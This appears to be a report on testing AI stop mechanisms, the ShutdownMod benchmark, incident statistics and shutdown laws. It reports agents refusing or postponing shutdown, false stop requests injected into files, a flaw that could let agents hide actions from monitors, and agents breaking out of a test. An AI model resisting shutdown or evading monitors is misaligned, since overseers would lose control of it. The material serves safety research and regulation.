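| The classifier doesn't block too much ordinary work | Yes, customers can count the blocked requests |
| Training environments have no route to the internet | Only with access to the company's systems |
| Staff have repaired every flagged environment | Only with the company's records and a sample of environments |
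| There is "stronger evidence" of aligned behaviour | Not until the company says which results would be enough |

Outsiders may not know about a pause while it is happening. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own training for several weeks. By then, most of that training had resumed.

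Access to a company's systems helps reviewers find weaknesses. In a pilot review, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified this.

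On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can get access to saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This access could let assessors check the third and fourth criteria in the table. Blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* objects that the access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused.

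The agreements came 80 days after OpenAI restarted the large run it had held back in August, too late to inform that decision. For future runs, OpenAI now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough. According to The Insider, every research task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case. An assessor could compare a restart with its safety case if OpenAI shares the document and decides what evidence would be enough before it sees the results.

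## How is the mechanism tested, and what can tests show?

Verification checks whether a mechanism meets its specification, while validation checks whether a mechanism built to that specification makes the system safe in use. Suppose the wholesaler's payment gateway refuses every payment from the invoice agent within seconds of the accountant's command, as specified. The gateway would pass verification, but it would fail validation if the agent could still pay a fraudster by logging in to the bank's website.

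ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) treats verification and validation separately and includes sample documentation for each. It lists functional and non-functional tests under verification. In software engineering, functional tests check what a system does, and non-functional tests check how well it does it, such as how fast or under how heavy a load. The document lists retrospective validation under validation. Drug manufacturers use this term for judging a process by the records of its past production, and an AI operator could judge its mechanism by the records of real stops. ISO/IEC add that testing should take account of how control passes to the controller. A test that begins with an engineer already logged in therefore leaves out part of the mechanism.

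| Method | Property it tests | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Formal check of the state logic | No sequence of events leads out of the controlled state without a release | Code that differs from the design; routes the designers forgot |
| Component test | One part does its job | Faults in the connections between parts |
| End-to-end test | A command changes what happens outside the system | Faults that depend on rare timing or conditions |
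| Fault injection | The stop works although something else is broken | Faults nobody thought of; most combinations of faults |
| Proof test | A rarely used safeguard works today | Faults that arise later; parts the test bypasses |
| Partial test on a live system | The real command path works | Faults that appear only when everything stops at once |
| Unannounced drill | People notice, decide and act in time | Technical faults beyond the point where the drill ends |
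| Security test of the command path | Unauthorised people can't stop or release the system | Attacks the testers don't know; misuse of valid access |

### Checking the state logic

A model checker is a program that works through every sequence of events a design allows. It needs the system described as a finite state machine, which is a limited number of states and the transitions between them. A language model has far too many internal states for this, but its stop mechanism may have only a few dozen.

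Suppose the payment gateway saves its settings one second after each change and loads the saved settings when it restarts. Its designers want to prove that only a release command can reopen it. A model checker would find this counterexample:

1. The accountant blocks the agent, and the gateway starts to refuse payments.
2. The power fails before the gateway has saved the block.
3. The gateway restarts with its old settings and accepts payments again.

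A tester who cuts the power at random moments would rarely hit the one second between confirming the block and saving it. Saving the block before confirming it fixes the problem. The model checker's proof covers only the design, so programmers can still make a mistake when they turn it into code. The model checker also doesn't examine the bank's website if the designers forgot about that route.

### Parts, whole chains and injected faults

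A stop mechanism can pass its tests and still fail to stop a command that is already running. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a harness built for desktop computers and lists 30 decisions that such a program has to make, with a test for each. One requirement is that no new tool may start after a stop command, and the harness passed its tests for this. Joshi then interrupted a 30-second command partway through. In all three attempts, the harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end and made its change. The requirement covered only new actions, so the harness could meet it without stopping those already running.

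Joshi's procedure tests a stop at six moments: before a request goes to the model, during the model's reply, while the harness waits for a person's approval, during a slow add-on script, while a tool is working, and during the wait before a retry. The tester repeats two of these tests thirty times, because the result can depend on which of two nearly simultaneous events comes first. Afterwards, the tester checks for new requests and for programs that are still running.

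One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten runs, and Joshi found no cause. If a stop really fails one time in ten, a tester who tries it three times has a 73% chance of seeing no failures.

An end-to-end test should also use the configuration that customers use. Joshi's harness can run in two ways, and the default tests covered only one. In the other, 32 recorded comparisons and six test files had been failing unnoticed.

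Fault injection means breaking something on purpose to see what happens. Liu and colleagues did this by cutting the link between a receiver and its gateways. Joshi placed a relay between the harness and the model provider to delay, cut or refuse traffic. When the relay answered every request with an overload message, the harness stopped trying after about 260 seconds, although the time shown on its display was still about five minutes away. Operators rely on the status display during a fault, so they need to know that it is right then.

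Testers can't inject every combination of faults. Twenty possible faults make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Combinations that share a cause, such as a power cut that also disables the network, are a sensible place to start.

Testers can check the tests themselves by planting mistakes. Joshi changed single details of the program, such as a retry limit from four to three, to see whether any test would fail. The wholesaler could secretly remove the nightly job from the gateway's block list. If the completeness test still passes, it can't reliably detect omissions from the list.

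Joshi both built and tested the program, without an outside reviewer, so these results are weak evidence about how common such faults are in other harnesses.

### Tests on systems in use

A proof test reduces the probability of failure on demand only for the faults it can reveal. Suppose it reveals a share *c* of the dangerous faults, and the rest stay hidden until engineers replace the equipment after a time *M*. With fault rate λ and test interval *T*, the average probability of failure is then approximately

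*c*λ*T*/2 + (1 − *c*)λ*M*/2

The earlier calculation for a single channel, with one dangerous fault per million hours and a yearly test, gave 0.44%. If the test reveals only 90% of faults and the equipment stays in use for ten years, the result rises to 0.83%. The 10% of faults that the test misses account for more than half of this.

Testers can easily miss faults in the last part of the chain because they avoid interrupting real work. If they disconnect the gateway before sending the stop signal, the test doesn't show whether the gateway would have blocked anything. The test can also create a fault if someone forgets to reconnect the gateway, so a second person should check that it is reconnected.

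Process plants test emergency valves by closing them perhaps a tenth of the way while production continues, which shows that a valve isn't stuck but not that it closes tightly. The operator of a hosted model could similarly stop one server out of a hundred, or one test account. This would reveal an expired key or a wrong network address, but not that the gateway fails when 10,000 customers' programs retry at once, or that hospital staff can't handle the workload by hand. An occasional full stop, at a quiet hour and with the fallback ready, can reveal both problems.

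The mechanism also needs a test before a system goes back into use. In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for training and evaluating highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, before restarting any agents after an incident, operators should check that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work.

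### Drills and security tests

An unannounced drill measures how much of the time budget people use. It should start with a realistic sign of trouble, such as a forged invoice, and end only when someone has stopped a test copy of the agent. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the agencies recommend drills and independent outside auditors. A tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an emergency together, can reveal that nobody has the authority to stop a system, but it can't show whether the person with that authority would answer a call at night.

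MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. Drills can show where this is true. If staff repeatedly need twelve minutes to respond and the harm takes five, the operator needs an automatic stop, because more practice is unlikely to close the gap. Staff who have had many drills may also mistake a real alarm for another drill.

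In a security test, authorised testers send commands that the mechanism should refuse. Joshi tests permission rules by taking a form that the harness accepts and varying it slightly at every point. Testers can check signed commands the same way, by changing the target, serial number or expiry time in a valid release order. The gateway should refuse each altered version. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies recommend security tests by both people and AI systems, but by AI systems only where actions outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems.

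A security test should also include ordinary work. One change to Joshi's harness hid files containing passwords and passed a security review. The change also kept some projects from reading their own settings, but this went undetected because the review covered only what the harness blocked.

### How ShutdownMod tests an agent's response

Testing whether an AI agent stops when asked requires a different method, because the result can depend on the task and on the wording of the request. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, turn recordings of agents at work into shutdown tests. Elliott Thornley, who stated the shutdown problem, is one of the researchers. A test has three steps:

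1. Take a recording of an agent working on a task.
2. Cut it off at a randomly chosen point.
3. Add a stop request, and let the model under test continue from there.

The model can stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or first ask for a check of the request's signature. The researchers' software blocks any further work the model proposes, so the test can't affect anything real. Researchers can make new tests from new recordings without inventing tasks.

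Before the request to stop arrives, the model gets a fingerprint, a short code that identifies the trusted operator's key. The software signs the full text of the request together with the task and the time. If the model asks for a check, the software reports the result, but the model still decides whether to stop. It may also stop without checking.

The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and from SWE-chat, which contains real developers' conversations with coding agents. Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on 50 tasks from each source, with six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, or 63,000 trials in all. They counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed or refused the stop or went on with the task:

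| Scenario | Reason given in the request | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct stop | None | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Managerial intervention | A human overseer wants an emergency halt | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Production incident | An emergency elsewhere needs the computers | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| Scheduled shutdown | A scheduler has issued a shutdown signal | 1.0% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
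| Task cancellation | The team that requested the task has cancelled it | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Token-budget warning | The agent has used 95% of its budget | 1.5% | 4.4% | 1.2% |

The totals were 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4%. Some models took the budget warning as a reason to hurry, so a stop order should not sound like a deadline. Others put their task first or doubted that a request was genuine. A separate AI model classified these stated reasons, which may not be the real causes of the models' behavior.

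Compliance also depended on the point of interruption. On Terminal-Bench, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B was non-compliant in 21.6% of trials near the start of a recording and 2.9% near the end. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro's non-compliance rose from 1.6% near the start to 6.1% near the end. A test that always interrupts at the same point could miss either problem.

### With and without the signature check

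Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without the signature check, with 300 planned trials per model and benchmark. Their published comparison of non-compliance is misleading, because in these runs they counted every reply without a stop as non-compliant. In the main runs, they put empty or unusable replies in a separate category. The share of trials in which the model stopped is a fairer comparison, and an operator cares most about that share anyway:

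| Model (developer) | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, without | SWE-chat, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 97.4% | 91.3% | 73.9% | 52.5% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 87.6% | 84.0% | 71.5% | 93.3% | 97.4% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 96.3% | 89.0% | 94.1% | 70.9% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 99.2% | 93.3% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 100.0% |
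| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 92.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 97.1% | 96.3% | 93.9% | 77.0% | 99.9% |

Most models stopped more often with the check, but the increase was sometimes much smaller than it appears in the published comparison. For Fable 5 on SWE-bench, non-compliance fell from 3.7% to 0.1%, while the share of stops rose only from 96.3% to 97.1%. With the check, DeepSeek stopped much less often on Terminal-Bench. A fifth of its replies there contained neither a valid stop nor further work, possibly because the reply format was more complicated.

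The improvement may not come from the signature itself, because the runs with the check also gave the models instructions about shutdown and named a trusted operator. GPT-5.6-Sol used the check in only 6.9% of its Terminal-Bench trials, yet it stopped more often when the check was available. A successful check also doesn't guarantee that a model will stop. In SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the software had confirmed the signature.

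In a further test without the check, Biyani and colleagues hid false stop requests in files and database results that the agents read during their tasks. Here, stopping was the error. Each model met 32 such requests, and the number that stopped it was:

- Gemini 3.1 Pro: 26
- Grok 4.6: 15
- GPT-5.6-Sol: 12
- Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro: 5 each
- Fable 5: 1
- Qwen 3.8 27B: 0

The researchers conclude that, without a way to check the source, agents that make fewer errors of one kind make more of the other. That fits Gemini better than Fable. All the false requests used the managerial wording, and when a genuine request on Terminal-Bench used the same wording, Fable stopped in 96% of cases. Fable could therefore tell genuine requests from false ones quite well without a signature. Nobody ran the false requests with the check switched on, so we don't know how much the check would have protected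 the other models.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Biyani and colleagues had two other models rate the transcripts from 0 for a real conversation to 1 for a test. The SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.43 before the stop request and 0.79 with it, while both benchmarks stayed above 0.9 with and without it. Transcripts of real use from a separate collection scored 0.81, so the raters found the SWE-chat tests with the stop request about as realistic as real use. The researchers didn't ask the tested models whether they recognised a test, and what those models recognised remains unknown.

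ShutdownMod doesn't test the rest of the mechanism. A model's decision to stop doesn't show that a real process would end and stay off. The test would also count a model as fully compliant if it kept people from sending the request.

### What 3,000 successful trials prove

If a mechanism fails with probability *p*, the chance that it succeeds in all of *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure probability that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

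*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If the mechanism succeeds in all 3,000 tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability of failure is about 0.1%. If the true probability of failure were higher, 3,000 tests without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Trials, all successful | Upper bound on the failure probability | Safety integrity level with the same limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | None |
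| 30 | 10% | SIL 1 |
| 300 | 1% | SIL 2 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | SIL 3 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | SIL 4 |

Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 trials if there are no failures and about 4,700 if there is one. The 3,000-trial test is also hard to pass. A mechanism with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% has only a 5% chance of completing it without a failure. To have a 90% chance, the mechanism must fail no more than about once in 28,000 attempts on average.

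The bound assumes that the trials are independent. Each model in ShutdownMod had 3,000 planned trials per data source, but they came from only 50 tasks, with 60 trials each. If all 60 trials of a task always had the same outcome, there would be only 50 independent results, and the bound would be 5.8%. In general, *m* trials per task with a correlation of ρ between them are worth

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

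independent trials. With ρ = 0.1, 3,000 trials are worth about 435, and the bound is 0.7%. Biyani and colleagues accordingly warn that observing no failures doesn't prove that there is no risk.

The trials must also represent real use. Grok 4.6 failed to stop in at most one of its SWE-bench trials, which alone would suggest a failure probability below 0.2%. But it failed to stop in 0.6% of trials on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. When it got a scheduled-shutdown request on Terminal-Bench without a signature check, it failed to stop in 34% of trials.

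Three things make it especially difficult to apply old test results to real use:

- **Model updates.** Results for one model don't carry over to the next. In a smaller test with only the direct request, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 was non-compliant in 44% of 50 tasks and its Opus 5 in none. Kimi K2.6 was non-compliant in 16% and Kimi K3 in 4%. If a provider replaces the model behind a hosted service, the count of successful trials has to start again.
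- **Rare conditions.** Suppose a stop always fails when the network is overloaded, and the test network never is. All 3,000 trials succeed. But the trouble that makes a stop necessary may also overload the network, perhaps in one emergency out of five, and the real failure probability is then 20%. Testers should therefore create such conditions deliberately and count the results for each one separately.
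- **Adversaries.** If one in a million possible commands gets past the gateway's checks, 3,000 random attempts have a 0.3% chance of finding it. An attacker who finds it can use it every time.

### A test plan for the payment block

The wholesaler's specification might require the gateway to start rejecting all of the invoice agent's payments within 5 seconds of a valid command and continue until an authorised release. The company can run most of the tests on a copy of the gateway, the agent and its helper programs. A simulated bank accepts every payment that reaches it, so any payment that gets past the gateway shows up there.

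| Property | Test | The mechanism passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3,000 automatic stops at random moments: 1,000 in normal operation, 1,000 under heavy load and 1,000 with one network link cut; four unannounced drills a year, one at night | No payment reaches the simulated bank more than 5 seconds after the command; in every drill, staff block the agent within 15 minutes of the first suspicious invoice |
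| Completeness | Send payments through the harness, the queue, the sub-agent and the nightly job after the block; search for leftover programs, tasks and working keys until after 2 a.m. | The bank receives nothing, and the search finds nothing |
| False activation | Replay 20,000 honest payments without a stop command; then block the invoice agent and send travel expenses | The gateway rejects none of the 20,000, and the travel expenses go through |
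| Unauthorised commands | Send stop and release orders with a wrong signature, target or serial number, with an expired time, or from someone without the right to issue them | The gateway refuses and records every one, and still obeys a genuine order straight afterwards |
| Safe release | Restart every server during a block; then give a valid release order with old payments still in the queue | The block survives the restart; after the release, no old payment goes out, and the agent stays off until someone starts it |

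The 15-minute limit comes from the time budget. At £500 every two minutes, the sub-agent could pay out at most about £3,750 in 15 minutes. The 3,000 automatic stops take 50 hours at one trial a minute, and each of the three conditions has its own bound of 0.3% on the failure probability. Staff can't repeat a drill thousands of times, and twelve successful drills in a row would still be compatible with a failure probability of 22%. Drills are therefore more useful for finding faults in a procedure than for showing that it is reliable.

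If a trial fails, the team finds the cause, adds the case to the tests and starts counting again from zero. Otherwise, the team could repeat the test until it got 3,000 successes.

The copy may differ from the real gateway, so once a month staff also use a test agent to send one penny to one of the company's own accounts. They block the agent, confirm with the bank that a second payment has not arrived, and release the block.

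Lu requires a new check whenever someone changes the relevant configuration, and notes that a successful check confirms only the conditions it covered. For the payment block, these changes call for new tests:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Completeness, false activation and any tests of the agent's response to a stop request |
| New tool, account, sub-agent or scheduled job | Completeness, including the new route |
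| New gateway software, settings or network | All of them |
| New signing key | Unauthorised commands and the one-penny test |
| New staff, shifts or phone system | A drill |
| Much higher payment volume | Time under heavy load |
| A real stop, a missed stop or a false alarm | The test that should have predicted the result, with the new case added |

None of these tests would reveal the agent's login to the bank's website, because they cover only routes the company already knows about. Someone should therefore compare the bank's list of payments with the gateway's once a month. A payment that appears only on the bank's list has bypassed the gateway.

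## What does the law require, and how often are harmful systems stopped?

Tests can show whether a stop mechanism works, but few laws on AI require a company to have one. Perez examined some 1,400 reported cases of harm involving AI to find out what, if anything, had stopped the system. In about 80% of the cases he kept, nothing had stopped the system.

### How often somebody stops a harmful system

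The cases come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reports that AI harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. It held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop his method. Two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. For each incident, they read the database's summary and up to eight reports, and answered three questions:

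- Was the AI system central to the harm?
- What, if anything, stopped the system?
- If nothing did, could something have stopped it, and what was missing?

Where the models disagreed, Perez decided the case himself or applied rules that he had fixed in advance. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI had played only a minor part, which left 1,213. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them. In the other 241, the stop came from one of these sources:

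| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A company's decision to withdraw or suspend it | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 | 13% |

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016 because it posted racist messages. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes. In 2022, a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in São Paulo's metro.

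Under the study's rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop, but this rule is hard to apply. In 2016, a security robot at a California shopping mall ran into a small child, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. Perez doesn't count this as a stop, but he does count Uber's decision to suspend its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, although that harm was also complete.

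The 80% is also not a probability of failure on demand, because many of these incidents involved no mechanism that could have failed. Successful stops are probably underrepresented, because the database collects things that went wrong and an operator who stops a system before it does harm has little to report.

### What was missing

Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had a means of stopping the system and didn't use it, like the riders at Davis station. In the other 632, something needed for a stop was missing.

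Some harmful systems were not stopped because the technology to do so did not exist. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras did not distinguish from the bright sky, and no existing system could have detected the danger in time. In other cases, the technology existed but nobody had the authority to use it or to make someone else use it. American courts relied for years on COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers had documented its errors and racial bias, and switching it off would have been easy, but no institution was responsible for reviewing and withdrawing it.

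| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share with authority missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

The pattern also changes with the system's autonomy. The authority to order a stop was missing in 87% of these cases when the system only produced an output, but in 14% when it pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision. A law that only lets an official order a stop would therefore have done little about most of the autonomous systems, because somebody first had to build a way to stop them.

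However, this result provides little evidence about software agents like the wholesaler's invoice agent. Perez found only 30 cases in which an autonomous system lacked the technology needed to stop it. Fifteen involved vehicles, eight involved robots and six involved software agents.

Institutions stopped autonomous systems in 32% of incidents, compared with 23% for systems that assisted a human decision and 18% for those that only produced an output. People may be warier of autonomous machines, or these machines may cause more alarming harm, but the data don't show which explanation is right.

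### How reliable the classification is

The two models' answers about what had stopped the system matched in 80% of incidents, but their answers about whether a stop was feasible matched in only 60%. Some answers match by chance, especially when one answer is very common. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.46 for what had stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility.

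The models may also be wrong when they agree. Perez checked 24 incidents on which both had agreed, most of them difficult, and changed the result in five.

The claim that authority was usually missing depends heavily on one rule. When AI-generated content such as a deepfake spreads through online platforms, the study always classifies the missing element as legal, on the ground that the main need is a duty to take the content down. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases with missing authority. If all 249 counted as missing technology instead, the overall share with authority missing would fall from 80% to 41%. Reclassifying them all would go too far, since a duty to remove content would help in many of these cases. The result for physical harm hardly depends on the rule.

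The finding that most systems kept running is more reliable. In 83% of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically throughout, nothing stopped the system.

### Seven binding laws out of forty instruments

Institutions, rather than built-in switches, were behind 87% of the stops, so their legal powers matter. The forty instruments in Perez's survey are laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement or power to stop something:

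| Law | What it provides | What the stop affects |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Built-in stop for high-risk systems; duty on deployers to suspend use; powers to withdraw systems and models from the market | The system in use and its sale |
| South Korea's informatization law | Government agencies can request an emergency shutdown | The system in use |
| South Korea's AI law | The science minister can order a company to end a violation of its safety duties | The company's service |
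| Vietnam's AI law (2025) | After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system; the state can also require suspension or recall | The system in use and its sale |
| China's rules on generative AI (2023) | Providers must stop producing illegal content; regulators can suspend the service | Content or the service |
| China's rules on humanlike AI services (2026) | Providers must limit or stop a service that has a major security threat, and keep records; regulators can order it stopped | The service |
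| California's AI Transparency Act (2024) | A developer must revoke a licence within 96 hours if the licensee has removed the system's ability to mark its content as AI-generated | One licensee's use |

The other 33 instruments either don't mention stopping or don't make it binding. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, for instance, provide for delaying a model's development or release, but not for stopping a model already in service.

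The survey leaves out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes. A regulator used aviation law to ground the 737 MAX, and California's motor vehicle department suspended a robotaxi company's testing permit in 2021. So where AI controls equipment that an authority already regulates, the law is stronger than you would conclude from the figure of seven out of forty. Such laws may not cover an agent that handles office work.

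### The EU's stop button

The EU AI Act's requirements for a stop apply to high-risk systems. A system that sorts emergency patients is high-risk, but the wholesaler's invoice agent probably isn't.

Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to build a high-risk system so that the people assigned to oversee it can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The provider must also explain the oversight measures in the instructions for use.

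Under Article 26(5), the deployer, such as a hospital that uses the system, must monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. Perez points out that this leaves the deployer to judge whether there is a risk, without giving it any independent means of finding out. The suspension also affects only that deployer. If one hospital finds that the system overlooks heart attacks and suspends it, other hospitals keep using it until they, the provider or the authority act.

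Authorities can require the provider to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system within at most 15 working days, and can intervene if the provider doesn't comply, but they can't press the stop button themselves. A recall may include disabling a system already in use, but a deadline in days helps little when harm develops within minutes.

The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, the kind that other companies build into their own products. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

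The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. The Commission had proposed a delay partly because the harmonised standards were late. These technical documents describe how providers can meet the Act's general requirements. They are particularly important for Article 14 because, as Perez notes, the Act doesn't define the safe state that a stopped system must reach.

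### South Korea, NIST and California

Article 60 of South Korea's informatization law has provided for emergency shutdown since 2020. The science minister may list it among the minimum safety measures and recommend that companies adopt it. The head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate it if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to.

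Companies must therefore obey the request, but they don't have to build a shutdown function. A company without one might argue that lacking it is good cause for not complying. Perez adds that the power to make the request is spread across the whole central government, with no dedicated body to use it in an emergency. South Korea's newer AI law mentions emergency shutdown only once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

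In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary. Its item MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities for overriding or deactivating AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use. That wording doesn't clearly cover a system that does harm while working exactly as intended.

California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have required developers to say in advance when they would carry out a full shutdown, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Some operators of large computing clusters would also have had to be able to carry out a shutdown, so a second company could have acted if the developer didn't. California's later law on frontier AI, S.B. 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report serious incidents. Neither law gives the officials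 who receive the reports any power to stop a model.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want to create such a power at the federal level. They introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. A sponsor's draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dates from ten days earlier.

The introduced bill seems to follow the draft closely. The official record of the U.S. House of Representatives gives it the same long title. Perez's description of its capabilities, emergency orders and appeals matches the draft, including the paragraph numbers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the same thresholds and penalties. These accounts don't mention the draft's rules on correcting defects and on confidentiality, so those may have changed.

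The draft covers AI systems developed with computing power worth over $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update the definitions every year.

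The revenue test could exclude new models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model had earned nothing in 2025. If each model counts as a separate technology, the law wouldn't cover a new model, however dangerous, until at least the year after its release. A company that only publishes a model's weights might also be exempt, because it doesn't offer a service.

**Required capabilities.** Within 90 days, DHS would have to issue rules that require companies to be able to:

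- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

**Graduated measures.** DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as throttling the system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would have to take into account the disruption these measures could cause to critical infrastructure. The range of measures is close to the controlled states described at the start. The sponsors' press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), overstates the bill by listing throttling as a required ability, when DHS would only have to consider requiring it.

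**Covered incidents.** Companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days. An event counts if it happens outside structured testing and the AI system:

- sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended conduct;
- conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
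- gets out of control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

**Emergency orders.** If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary can, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, order the company to take proportionate action. The company would carry out the order because the government would have no shutdown button of its own, according to Anadolu Agency. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm to DHS that it has complied.

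DHS would then have to verify this through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. This is a strength, because most of the other provisions rely on the company's word. The Secretary would also have to report each order to Congress.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also take the order to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

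Violations could bring fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders. The higher fine is about 15 times the average daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but about 15% of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion.

### Would the bill have covered the incidents behind it?

Rep. Ted Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face and the withdrawal of Fable 5, but the bill probably wouldn't have covered either.

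Anadolu Agency and Broadband Breakfast both point out that the attack on Hugging Face began in a test, while the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI hadn't released one of the models involved. The draft defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, so DHS could argue that the test ended when the agents broke out, though a company facing fines would surely dispute that.

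Researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the model had not killed anyone, hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own. Such a discovery is a warning that a covered incident might happen, but the draft allows an emergency order only after one has happened.

The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the government intervene earlier. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would instead have NIST develop ways to discover, track and control AI agents.

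### What the texts leave out

The table compares the main stopping provisions with four requirements for a mechanism that works and is hard to misuse.

| Text | Access control | Testing | Reliability | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Names the deployer's overseers; no rule for verifying a stop command | General testing documents; no specific test of the stop | No time limit or maximum failure rate; backups are optional | No conditions for restarting |
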